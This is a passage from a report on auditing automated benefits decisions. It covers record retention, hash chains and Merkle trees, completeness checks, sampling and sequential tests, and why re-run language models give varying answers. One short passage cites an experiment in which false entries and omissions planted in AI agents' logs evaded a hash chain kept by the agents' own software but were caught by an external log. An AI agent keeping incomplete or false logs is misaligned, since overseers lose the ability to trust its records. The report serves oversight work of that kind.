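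"Accountable Algorithms" acknowledges that procedural regularity doesn't make the rules good. The Australian software might have passed a test of regularity for the step that cancelled payments, since it applied the same unlawful rule to everyone. The paper's tools also work best when designers include them from the start, so they are of limited use for a benefits system that is already ten years old. Cobbe and colleagues' approach proves less about any one calculation, but an operator can begin keeping better records at any time.

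### What developers log today

*Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers log in 85 machine learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, chosen because they showed some concern for fairness, privacy, explanation or safety. The study found 2,937 relevant lines of code that write to a log and classified a sample of 340 by hand.

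Of these 340 lines, 249 (73.2%) recorded no metric and mostly served for debugging. Another 48 recorded training settings, 17 recorded performance, 15 recorded the model's learned weights, and the purpose of the other 11 was unclear. The researchers found that developers weren't logging fairness or privacy measures. Twelve developers replied when asked whether their logs supported responsible AI, and one wrote, "in no way, because the top-down commitment is missing".

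Public code is limited evidence about a benefits agency, and much of this logging concerned training rather than live decisions. The missing fairness measures are also less serious than they seem, because an auditor with complete decision records and the applicants' group membership can calculate such measures later, including ones nobody had thought of at the time. The auditor can't recover the individual cases from a stored fairness figure alone. The strong habit of logging for debugging is more worrying, because a programmer fixing a crash has little reason to store the letter, the threshold or the appeal result.

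Ojewale and colleagues provide a small open-source library to show that developers can add an audit trail without much new code. They haven't yet tested whether auditors find it useful or whether organisations keep it up to date. They caution that a trail shows the order of events but not which event caused another. If complaints rose a week after a new release, the log would be a good reason to investigate the release, but it wouldn't show that the release caused the rise.

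### How long operators must keep records

The AI Act's basic logging rule, set out on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that vendors and operators can identify risks and major modifications and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article lists no fields for benefits, hiring or credit, so an agency could log many events and still leave out the threshold or the reason an official overruled the system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a log can technically satisfy the logging duty and still be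 useless as evidence of human oversight.

Article 19, as summarised in *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), requires vendors to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for operators. According to *Agentic process evidence*, all three articles follow the AI Act's postponed timetable, so they apply to benefits, hiring and credit from 2 December 2027.

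Keeping logs for six months is not enough for a yearly audit. If the invented agency deletes its logs after six months and the auditor arrives on 1 January to examine the previous year, the logs for January to June will be gone. With an even workload, they would cover about 50,000 of the year's 100,000 decisions. The agency could hardly claim that six months suited the system's purpose, but the law lets it make the initial judgement.

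California is stricter with employers. Its employment discrimination rules require them to keep applications and personnel records for at least four years from the date of the record or the employment decision, whichever is later. Since 1 October 2025, these rules have explicitly covered data from automated decision systems. This gives rejected applicants and regulators a realistic chance of finding the evidence.

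The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, lets organisations keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) accordingly treats deletion policies as part of record-keeping. The GDPR sets no general retention period, so the operator has to justify the period by the purpose the records serve. The invented agency could justify keeping full decision records until both the deadline for appeals and the next audit have passed, but the possibility that they might prove useful would be a poor reason to keep them indefinitely. Once an audit has begun, the agency should suspend routine deletion for cases within the audit's scope.

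### Making later changes detectable

An auditor also needs to know whether anyone has edited the records since the decision. The usual method uses a hash function, which turns any record into a short string of fixed length. With a secure function such as SHA-256, even a small edit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

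hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

The symbol ‖ means that the software joins the two pieces of data. SHA-256 takes too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a simpler function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the applicant's score and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from an agreed value, here 5. The second applicant, with a score of 412, is the one the invented agency wrongly refused. A manager later changes the score to 388 to hide the mistake.

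| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 575 | 540 | 575 |
| 2 | 412 | 437 | 388 | 413 |
| 3 | 455 | 514 | 455 | 346 |

If the manager changes only the score, the auditor recalculates the second hash as 413 but finds 437 in the log. If the manager changes that hash as well, the third no longer matches. Replacing both hashes makes the chain consistent again, but it then ends in 346 instead of 514. To catch this, the auditor needs a copy of the original final hash from somewhere the manager couldn't reach.

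The agency should therefore regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider, such as the public audit office. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling AI agents, acknowledges that only an external copy can reveal that someone has rewritten the whole log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) criticises Amazon's cloud logging service because its integrity check relies on trust in Amazon, and so fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

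Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. Replaying the chain reveals the cut only if the auditor knows where the log should end, although Ojewale and colleagues claim that replaying it confirms that nobody has shortened it. In the toy example, the manager could delete the third entry, and the first two would still pass. *PerceptFence* (2026) states this limit for its own chain, whose check accepts a shortened log and even an empty one.

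Checking a chain also means going through every entry, which is awkward when one applicant wants proof about one record. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the software hashes each one to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, and C and D to get CD. Finally, it hashes AB and CD together to get the root, which the agency publishes. To prove that the third record belongs to the set, the agency gives the applicant that record, D and AB. The applicant calculates C, then CD, then the root, and compares the result with the published root, without seeing the other three records.

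Each extra level of a Merkle tree doubles the number of records it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. A set of a million records needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. With SHA-256, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The invented agency's 100,000 decisions would need 17 hashes. Certificate Transparency, a public system for logging the certificates that identify websites, already uses Merkle trees this way.

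Removing an entry breaks the chain. So that personal details can be deleted, *aiAuthZ* keeps them in encrypted form, outside the data that the chain's hashes cover directly. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted details, keeps the row with its hashes and adds an entry about the erasure. *Mandato* (2026), another design for AI agents, stores hashes of sensitive values instead of the values.

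A plain hash does little to protect something as predictable as a date of birth, because anyone could hash every possible date and look for a match. The operator should add a secret random value before hashing, and delete that value along with the personal data. After the erasure, an auditor can still prove that the agency refused someone on 14 June, but can no longer judge whether the refusal was right.

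A hash chain or Merkle tree protects an entry from later changes, but it doesn't show that the entry was true when someone wrote it. If an official types in the wrong income, either one will protect the wrong figure.

### Checking that the log is complete

These methods also can't reveal a decision that never entered the log. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can only apply to decisions that pass through its software. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues more generally that leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor their published hash, so everything still verifies. It cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the logs of AI agents. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught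 all 28.

An auditor of past decisions can rarely install an outside log, but can compare the operator's log with other records of the same decisions. The invented agency has 100,000 log entries for the year, but its mailing contractor billed it for 101,200 decision letters. The auditor can't learn much from the difference of 1,200, because letters without entries and entries without letters partly cancel out, and so has to match letters to entries by case number. Suppose the matching gives the following result.

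| Letters | Number |
|---|---|
| First letter for a decision in the log | 99,700 |
| Duplicate or corrected letter for one of those decisions | 700 |
| Letter about a decision from the previous year | 150 |
| Letter with no matching decision in any log | 650 |
| Total | 101,200 |

The agency apparently made 650 decisions that it didn't log. It also logged 300 decisions that have no letter. Some of the letters may have gone out the following January, but any applicants who were never sent one may have missed their chance to appeal.

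Application counts provide another check. If the agency started the year with 4,000 open applications, received 102,500, had 1,500 withdrawn and ended with 4,350 still open, it must have decided 100,650. That matches the total in the log plus the 650 missing cases. Auditors can also check approvals against payments, since each of the 80,000 automatic approvals should lead to a first payment, and every first payment should trace back to an approval. They can't find missing refusals this way, because a refusal produces no payment.

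The comparison works only if the other records are independent of the log. If the agency's software prints letters from log entries, a decision missing from the log will have no letter either, and the two totals will still match. The contractor's bill is useful because it shows what the contractor posted, including letters that staff wrote by hand.

Missing records can change an audit's result considerably. Suppose all 650 unlogged decisions were refusals that staff had issued by hand when the system was down, and that 1,500 of the 15,000 automatic refusals were wrong. The error rate among these 15,650 refusals would be between 9.6%, if all the unlogged refusals were correct, and 13.7%, if all were wrong. The auditor should put the 650 cases in a separate stratum and ask the agency for the letters, application forms and any notes that staff kept.

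## Choosing which past decisions to examine

A qualified reviewer who needs an hour for each file would take about 60 years of full-time work to redo the invented agency's 100,000 decisions. Auditors therefore usually examine a sample. What they can conclude about the other decisions depends on which list they sampled from and how they selected the sample.

### What goes on the list

The auditor first decides whether each entry in the sampling frame is a person, a case or a decision. A woman whom an agency refused in March and again in May is one person with two decisions, and perhaps one case number. The decision is the natural unit for an error rate. In SNAP, the US food benefits programme, states check their own decisions under a federal rule, eCFR's *§ 275.11 Sampling*. The rule requires them to list every denial separately, even if one household has several in a month, and to review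 each one sampled.

Auditors who sample from a list of decisions can't directly tell how many people an error affected. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission reports that health insurers denied 20.4% of claims in 2024. But if an insurer denied a claim and then paid it after the doctor resubmitted it, the data contain two unlinked records, so the commission can't tell how many patients went without coverage.

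The unit also affects who is likely to be sampled. The US Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* describes checks on unemployment benefits in which auditors draw paid cases from a list of weekly payments. A claimant who received 20 payments is on that list 20 times. The sample represents payments well, but as a sample of claimants it would include too many long-term ones.

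The sample should be drawn from decisions made throughout the audit period. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), drew its sample from denials that 15 large private insurers in the Medicare programme issued in one week of June 2019. One week of denials can show that a problem exists, but not whether it gets worse in winter. SNAP states review about a twelfth of their sample each month. The Department of Labor samples unemployment denials weekly, and if a state misses some weeks, its rate carries a footnote stating that it doesn't cover all the state's denials.

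A long period can also combine decisions from different versions of the system. Suppose the invented agency released a new version on 1 July, and 4% of automatic refusals were wrong before that date and 20% after it. If each half of the year had the same number of automatic refusals, the error rate for the year would be 12%, which is wrong for both versions and hides the fivefold increase after the release. The governance log contains the release dates, so the auditor can treat each version as a separate stratum. This usually requires a larger sample, because each version needs enough files for its own estimate.

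Some people never got a decision. The invented agency had 1,500 withdrawn applications, and other people may have abandoned the online form before submitting it. The SNAP rule leaves out applications that households withdrew before a decision. That makes sense for measuring wrong denials, but an agency's results could improve because its form is so difficult that eligible people give up. A demand like HMRC's 14-page letter to Child Benefit claimants could have this effect. The auditor should draw a separate sample of withdrawals and unfinished forms, and ask those people why they stopped. People who never started an application leave no record, so the auditor would need a survey to find them.

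### Ways of selecting decisions

| Method | How the auditor selects files | Does it allow an estimate for all decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Full review | Takes every file | Yes, with no sampling error |
| Simple random | Gives every file the same chance | Yes, directly |
| Stratified random | Draws at random within each stratum | Yes, after weighting |
| Risk-based, by choice | Takes the files that look most suspicious | No |
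| Risk-based, by lottery | Gives suspicious files a higher chance, but every file some chance | Yes, after weighting |
| Complaint-led | Takes files that people complained about | No |

Full review has become more practical. *Testing Every Transaction Changes the Audit* (Adewole, 2026) describes sampling in accounting as a concession to limited hours, not an ideal. An auditor of the invented agency could use software to compare all 100,000 scores with the threshold in force at the time. But someone would still have to read an applicant's medical letter to judge whether it proved a disability. A sensible audit would run the software checks on every record and have people decide a sample of cases again.

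A simple random sample of 1,000 decisions would contain only about 150 automatic refusals and 50 staff decisions. Stratifying lets the auditor take more of these. Within a stratum, the SNAP rule generally recommends taking every *k*th case after a random start. To get 500 of the 15,000 refusals, the auditor would pick a random starting point among the first 30 files and take every 30th file from there. This works about as well as drawing files at random unless the list has a pattern that repeats at the same interval.

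Choosing the most suspicious files finds more errors for the same effort. However, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who seeks out difficult cases can't draw conclusions about average performance. If the invented agency's auditor takes 200 refusals with scores just below the threshold and finds 80 wrong, the agency can correct those 80, but the 40% error rate doesn't apply to the other 14,800 refusals. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which proposes checks on whether people understand AI-assisted research, suggests reserving some audits for random or stratified selection. The agency's auditor could do the same and report the results from hand-picked files separately.

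Complaints cover only a small share of decisions. According to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the US health policy organisation KFF, insurers on the HealthCare.gov marketplace denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks. Patients appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. This doesn't mean that a third of all the denials were mistaken, because people who appeal may have stronger cases, or just more time, than those who don't.

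By contrast, HHS OIG took a stratified random sample of 250 denied requests for advance approval of treatment, and found that 13% of such requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF studied different insurance plans and a different kind of denial, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure the bias in appeals. But only the HHS OIG figure estimates an error rate for a whole class of denials.

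### Keeping the operator out of the draw

To keep staff from steering the selection towards tidy files, the auditor should fix the list of files to sample from (the sampling frame) and record its hash, then choose a random starting number for the selection software, and then draw the files. If the agency knew the starting number before the list was fixed, it could reorder the list so that the software skipped embarrassing cases. Anyone with the list, the software and the starting number can repeat the draw.

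The SNAP rule also forbids substitutions once a household is in the sample. Suppose the invented agency can't find 20 of 500 sampled refusals, and 60 of the other 480 are wrong. The error rate in the sample is then between 12% and 16%, depending on how many of the missing refusals are wrong. Replacing them with 20 files that are easy to find would hide this uncertainty.

Operators may also ask to leave out a difficult period. APHSA, an association of US human services agencies, asked the federal government to remove all SNAP cases from October and November 2025 from that year's quality sample, because a government shutdown had disrupted benefits. Agencies can reasonably object to being penalized for a shutdown they didn't cause, but any wrong decisions still affected households. Putting the two months in a separate stratum would let auditors report the error rate with and without them.

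### How many files to examine

The answer depends on whether the auditor wants to rule out a serious error rate or measure the rate. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that *n* random files contain no error is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at 299 files:

0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.0495

If an auditor checks 299 randomly chosen files and finds no errors, they can rule out an error rate of 1% or more at 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives a quick approximation of this limit. If even one of the 299 files is wrong, the auditor can only rule out rates above about 1.6%.

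Finding at least one error takes fewer files when errors are common. For a 5% failure rate, *Comprehension Audits* lists 14 audits for a 50% chance of catching a failure, 45 for a 90% chance and 90 for a 99% chance. Finding one error shows that the system can go wrong but gives little idea of how often.

To measure a rate, the auditor guesses its rough size *p*, chooses an acceptable margin *e*, and calculates

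n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

For a rate near 10% and a margin of 2 percentage points, the required sample is 3.8416 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 865 files. Halving the margin to 1 point requires four times as many files, about 3,460. If the auditor has no estimate of the rate, they can use *p* = 0.5, which gives the largest sample for any given margin, or 2,401 files for a 2-point margin.

The size of a stratum has little effect on how many files the sample needs. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which used human reviewers to check an automated analysis of 19,405 publications, applied a finite-population correction. This multiplies the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the number of items in the population and n is the number sampled. For the agency's 15,000 refusals, the correction reduces the required sample from 865 files to about 818.

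Official programmes often settle for less. With 1,250 automatic refusals a month, the invented agency would have to review at least 258 a year under the SNAP formula for denials:

150 + 0.144 × (1,250 − 500) = 258

A state can review fewer cases, here 219, if it promises not to use the sample size to challenge the resulting error rate. For unemployment benefits, each state samples 150 cases for each of three types of denial, which gives a margin of nearly 5 percentage points around a 10% error rate. These samples may be large enough to track a trend over several years, but they aren't much use for comparing small groups.

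### The invented agency's error rate

The auditor draws 1,000 files from the agency's 100,000 logged decisions, and reviewers re-adjudicate them.

| Stratum | Decisions | Files examined | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals | 80,000 | 300 | 6 | 2% | 1,600 |
| Automatic refusals | 15,000 | 500 | 60 | 12% | 1,800 |
| Staff decisions | 5,000 | 200 | 16 | 8% | 400 |
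| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 82 | | 3,800 |

Dividing 82 by 1,000 gives a raw rate of 8.2%. This is far higher than the agency's overall error rate, because half the sampled files are automatic refusals, which make up only 15% of its decisions. To correct this, the auditor multiplies each stratum's error rate by its number of decisions and adds the results. That gives 3,800 wrong decisions out of 100,000, a weighted rate of 3.8%.

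For the confidence interval, the auditor calculates p(1 − p)/n in each stratum and multiplies it by the square of the stratum's share of all decisions:

- Approvals: 0.80² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 300 = 0.0000418
- Refusals: 0.15² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 500 = 0.0000048
- Staff decisions: 0.05² × 0.08 × 0.92 / 200 = 0.0000009

The sum is 0.0000475, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.0069. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.35 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2.4% to 5.2%.

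For wrong refusals alone, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or 2.85 percentage points. Across 15,000 refusals, the estimate is 1,800 ± 427 wrong refusals, or about 1,370 to 2,230.

Approvals account for 88% of the uncertainty in the overall rate, because they are so numerous and the auditor examined only 300. The usual approximation works poorly with only six errors, but an exact calculation puts the error rate for approvals between 0.7% and 4.3%, or about 600 to 3,400 wrong approvals. If the agency mainly wants the overall rate, the auditor should examine more approvals and fewer refusals. The table shows the margins of error for three ways of dividing 1,000 files, assuming the same error rates.

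| Approvals / refusals / staff decisions | Margin for all decisions | Margin for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 300 / 500 / 200 | ±1.4 points | ±2.8 points |
| 800 / 150 / 50 | ±1.2 points | ±5.2 points |
| 642 / 280 / 78 | ±1.1 points | ±3.8 points |

The second division gives each stratum files in proportion to its share of decisions. The third also gives more files to strata with more variable results, which makes the overall margin of error as small as possible. A benefits agency can easily defend the original division, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food and the overall rate loses only a little precision.

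If the 650 unlogged decisions were all wrong, the overall estimate would rise from 3.8% to 4.4%.

### Unequal chances and small groups

Weighting each file by the inverse of its chance of selection gives the same result. The auditor examined 500 of 15,000 refusals, so each had a 1 in 30 chance of selection and represents 30 refusals. Each sampled approval represents about 267 approvals, and each sampled staff decision represents 25. Adding up the weights of the wrong files gives 6 × 266.7 + 60 × 30 + 16 × 25 = 3,800. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), an audit of clinical AI systems, weights its results this way so that they describe all the decisions, including those in strata it sampled less heavily.

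An auditor can sample suspicious files more heavily and still get a valid estimate by weighting each file by the inverse of its chance of selection. Suppose a screening tool flags 1,000 of 15,000 refusals as doubtful. The auditor draws 250 of the flagged files, so each has a 1 in 4 chance of selection, and 250 of the other 14,000, so each has a 1 in 56 chance. Reviewers find 100 errors in the flagged files and 25 in the others. The raw error rate in the sample is 25%, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 4 + 25 × 56 = 1,800 wrong refusals, or 12% of all refusals.

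This sample contains 125 errors instead of 60, so the agency can correct more decisions immediately. But the margin of error widens from about 430 to 520 wrong refusals, because fewer files represent the unflagged majority. Favouring suspicious files can make an estimate more precise only if the tool predicts errors well enough.

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, develop this approach for company accounts. They give larger transactions a higher chance of selection and can use an AI system's predictions of which amounts are wrong, with results that remain valid even if the predictions are poor. Their method estimates the share of money that is wrong, so a benefits auditor who used it would give a £5,000 mistake a hundred times the weight of a £50 one. It is therefore better for estimating losses than for estimating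 how many people received a wrong decision.

Every file must have a known chance of selection above zero, and that chance should not be very small. If a file with a 1 in 5,000 chance is selected and its decision turns out to be wrong, that file alone adds 5,000 errors to the estimate. For similar reasons, the method in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) requires known selection chances and a minimum chance.

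Small groups also need oversampling. Only 1,000 of the invented agency's applicants, or 1%, are disabled, so a simple random sample of 1,000 decisions would include about ten of them. If the auditor draws 300 disabled applicants instead, the margin of error around a 10% error rate is 2.8 percentage points after the finite-population correction. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) draws half of each audit sample from each of two groups, whatever their shares of the population. This helps with comparing the groups, but without weights it would give disabled applicants half the influence on the agency's overall error rate.

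### Stopping early

Reviewing files is expensive, so an auditor who finds many errors early may want to stop, but doing so makes the result of an ordinary statistical test unreliable. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm in 5% of audits if the auditor checks the result only once, at the end. Checking at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance to about 19%. Zhou and colleagues note that a false alarm is certain if the auditor keeps collecting files and checking without limit.

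Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that allows constant checking. They imagine a sceptic who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that a system treats two groups differently. They apply it to a system's outputs, but the arithmetic also works for reviewers' findings. The auditor repeatedly draws one refusal of a disabled applicant and one of another applicant, and multiplies the sceptic's wealth by

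1 + λ(D − O)

D is 1 if the disabled applicant was wrongly refused and 0 if the refusal was correct, and O is defined the same way for the other applicant. The auditor must choose the stake λ before seeing the pair. With λ = 0.25, wealth grows by a quarter if only the disabled applicant was wrongly refused, shrinks by a quarter if only the other applicant was, and otherwise stays the same.

If both groups have the same error rate, the sceptic can't expect to gain. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the sceptic's wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. After 20 winning pairs and 5 losing ones, wealth is 1.25²⁰ × 0.75⁵ = 20.6, so the auditor can stop and report a difference. The paper's method adjusts λ after each pair so that wealth grows faster when there is a real gap. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed to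 detect it.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit, census and health insurance data. They compared it with a standard test repeated after each batch of results. Without a correction for the repeats, the standard test was occasionally faster, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. A version that halved the permitted false alarm rate with each batch was usually slower than betting.

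The betting test also kept false alarms under control when the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, while even the corrected standard test sometimes exceeded its false-alarm limit. However, the betting test may miss a gap that opens and later closes. If the invented agency introduced a biased version in March and withdrew it in May, the auditor would do better to test that version separately.

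A similar bet can test whether the rate of wrong refusals exceeds the agency's materiality threshold of 2%. The simplest bet that Zhou and colleagues describe compares how likely each result is under two error rates, here 10% and 2%. Each wrong refusal multiplies wealth by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each correct one by 0.90/0.98 = 0.918. Three wrong refusals in the first 24 files would bring wealth to 5³ × 0.918²¹, or about 21, which is enough to conclude that the rate is above 2%.

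The auditor shouldn't report 3 in 24, or 12.5%, as the error rate, because an audit that stops when errors have accumulated tends to overstate how common they are. To stop early and still estimate the rate, the auditor needs a confidence sequence, a series of intervals, one after each file, that with 95% probability all contain the true rate. Shekhar and colleagues stop their financial audits once the interval is narrow enough. *RiLACS* (2021), a method for checking election results, also lets officials keep counting ballots after the audit has confirmed the outcome, without raising the risk of error.

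The drawback of this flexibility is that a confidence sequence is wider than an ordinary interval from the same number of files. For the invented agency, a fixed sample of 1,000 files is the better choice for estimating the yearly error rate. A sequential test makes more sense if the agency suspects a problem with a new version and has to decide quickly whether to pause its refusals.

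## Re-running a past decision

The hypothetical agency's auditor now has 1,000 sampled decisions. Before anyone assesses whether the decisions were right, the auditor re-runs them to check that the agency's software produced them.

### Retrieving, reproducing and approximating

People use "replay" for several jobs. Suppose an agency refused a claim in March. The auditor can retrieve the decision record and read the score, the threshold and the outcome. This takes minutes and needs no working software, but the auditor has to trust the record. To reproduce the decision, the auditor runs the March version of the system on the March data. If nobody kept the March version, the auditor can approximate the decision by running a later version, but the result shows what the agency would decide now.

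Re-running past decisions is the only way to test whether a system works as its operator says it does. For example, an agency might approve one version of a system and accidentally run another. Its records would look normal, but re-running the decisions on the approved version wouldn't produce the recorded scores.

A decision can be wrong even if re-running it gives the same result. Re-running the Australian software that cancelled income support would only have repeated the unlawful cancellations. Re-running also can't reproduce what people did, so for the 200 staff decisions in the sample, the auditor can check the score and the flag that sent each case to staff, but not the official's judgement.

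### What the old system consists of

A good decision record contains the settings, the prompt, any documents or database entries the system looked up, and the input data as they were that day. To reproduce the decision, the auditor also needs the software itself: the program, the libraries it used, and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A version name alone doesn't guarantee that the weights are the same.

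Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, recommends that financial institutions keep all of this together as an executable bundle, along with any messages between AI programs. Descriptions of the model and logs of its prompts aren't enough, because nobody can run them.

Even in simple systems, it can be hard to re-run a decision with the original input data. If the agency has since corrected a wrong income figure, the re-run needs the wrong figure. A run with the corrected figure is also useful, but it shows what the system would have decided if it had been given the correct data. Dates are easy to miss. If a program calculates age from today's date, an audit a year later will make every applicant a year older. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system for running AI agents that avoids this by requiring programs to take the time from the log instead of the computer's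 clock.

### How a refreshed model changes old verdicts

Retraining can change decisions even if the code and thresholds stay the same. Han tested this on a simple credit model that used no language model and ran without randomness. The data came from home equity credit applications published by FICO, a credit-scoring company. The model used five facts about each applicant to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1. It approved applicants who scored below 0.45, referred those from 0.45 up to 0.55, and denied the rest.

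Han trained one version on 5,808 applications and an updated version on 7,745, then ran both on 1,937 applications not used to train either. The two versions ranked risk almost equally well, with areas under the curve (the usual measure) of 0.7901 and 0.7899. But 23 applicants, or 1.2%, got different verdicts from the two versions. The old version gave case 2270 a score of 0.5580 and denied it, while the new one gave it 0.5488 and referred it. Each version gave the same result in all ten runs. An auditor with only the new version would therefore get consistent results but be unable to reproduce the denial.

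All 23 applicants had old scores within 0.0161 of a threshold. Their scores had moved no further than those of typical applicants but had started closer to a threshold. The result didn't depend on the particular thresholds, since at least 14 verdicts changed with each of the 39 pairs Han tried.

These weren't a bank's real decisions, and the update was mild. A real update might add new variables or drop old ones, so 1.2% is not a reliable guide to what an auditor will find. The pattern is more useful than the rate because it suggests that, after a small update, a later version can replace the original fairly well in clear cases but poorly in cases near a threshold. Even at 1.2%, about 1,200 of the invented agency's 100,000 decisions would change.

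### When the model runs on a vendor's servers

Many operators don't have a copy of the language model they use. Instead, they send requests to an endpoint, an address on a vendor's servers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists what can change behind an endpoint while it appears to work normally. The vendor may update the model's weights, compress them to save money, replace the software that runs them or move the work to different hardware.

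Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints from 10 providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the prompt "x" and asked for a single token (a word or part of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compared averages over many requests. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

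The test can't distinguish new weights from a new chip, and either could change a borderline decision. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of one OpenAI model, so the invented agency could run the test all year and give the auditor the results, which would at least show which months need a closer look. However, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, disclosed the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for them by using prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, so that a tiny change in the model noticeably alters how often each answer appears.

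Vendors also replace models openly. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four dated releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus, which spanned 185 days, and ran each case three times per release. The second release gave the same usual verdict as the first in every case. The third and fourth each agreed with the first in 29 cases, but the cases that changed in the third weren't the ones that changed in the fourth. Every change was towards caution, such as "hold" instead of "buy". The newer verdicts may well be better, but an auditor can't use them to establish what the older release decided.

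A vendor can also remove settings that an auditor needs. When Han tried to run Claude Opus 5 at temperature zero, which removes deliberate randomness, the endpoint returned an error because Anthropic no longer supports that setting.

### Why a language model's answers vary

A language model produces text one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a raw score *z*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities using the temperature *T*:

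P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the invented agency uses a language model to judge whether a medical letter supports a claim, and the model gives "insufficient" a score of 2 and "sufficient" a score of 1. The software picks "insufficient" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. At zero, it always takes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, reusing the same seed, the starting number for the random choices, makes the software repeat its choices as long as the probabilities stay the same.

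The probabilities can differ between runs because computers round as they calculate. A machine that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, then 100.8, which it would round to 101. Real chips keep many more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions, and their order can affect the last digits of a score.

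The order of additions varies mainly because of batching. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together, and the size of this batch affects how the chip groups its additions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls varying batch sizes the largest source of the problem. The same letter could therefore get one answer when the server is quiet and another when it is busy. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the calculation may be perfectly repeatable for a given batch. This is little help to an auditor, who would have to know which other requests were in the batch.

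Running the model on one's own hardware with common open-source software doesn't guarantee the same output each time either, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *The Unseen Variable* recounts the AI company's demonstration, in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. After the company replaced the routines whose results depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

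Most of this variation does not change a yes-or-no decision. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chips, models and batch sizes and found that rounding had a negligible effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly changed those between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline cases are therefore the least stable, as with the credit model. But when a model writes out its reasoning first, an early change of wording can lead it to a different conclusion, so a decision may change on a re-run even if the probability of its final word was close to 1.

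Vendors could use the stable routines for everyone, but those routines are slow. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server that generated 931 tokens a second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch slowed to about 415 tokens a second. An auditor can tolerate a slow server, but re-runs with the stable routines may not reproduce an answer that the ordinary routines gave in March, even though the re-runs will match each other.

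### Repeated runs with one agent and with five

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and can use tools, such as a database search. Some operators chain several agents together, so that one extracts the facts, another assesses the risk and a third decides. Han tested how this affects repeatability, using a small open model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on Han's own computer. Han ran each case five times with different seeds and no temperature setting. The table shows how often, on average, a case received its most common verdict.

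| Cases | One agent | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| 32 invented financial cases | 91.2% | 75.0% |
| 32 real credit applications | 86.3% | 65.6% |

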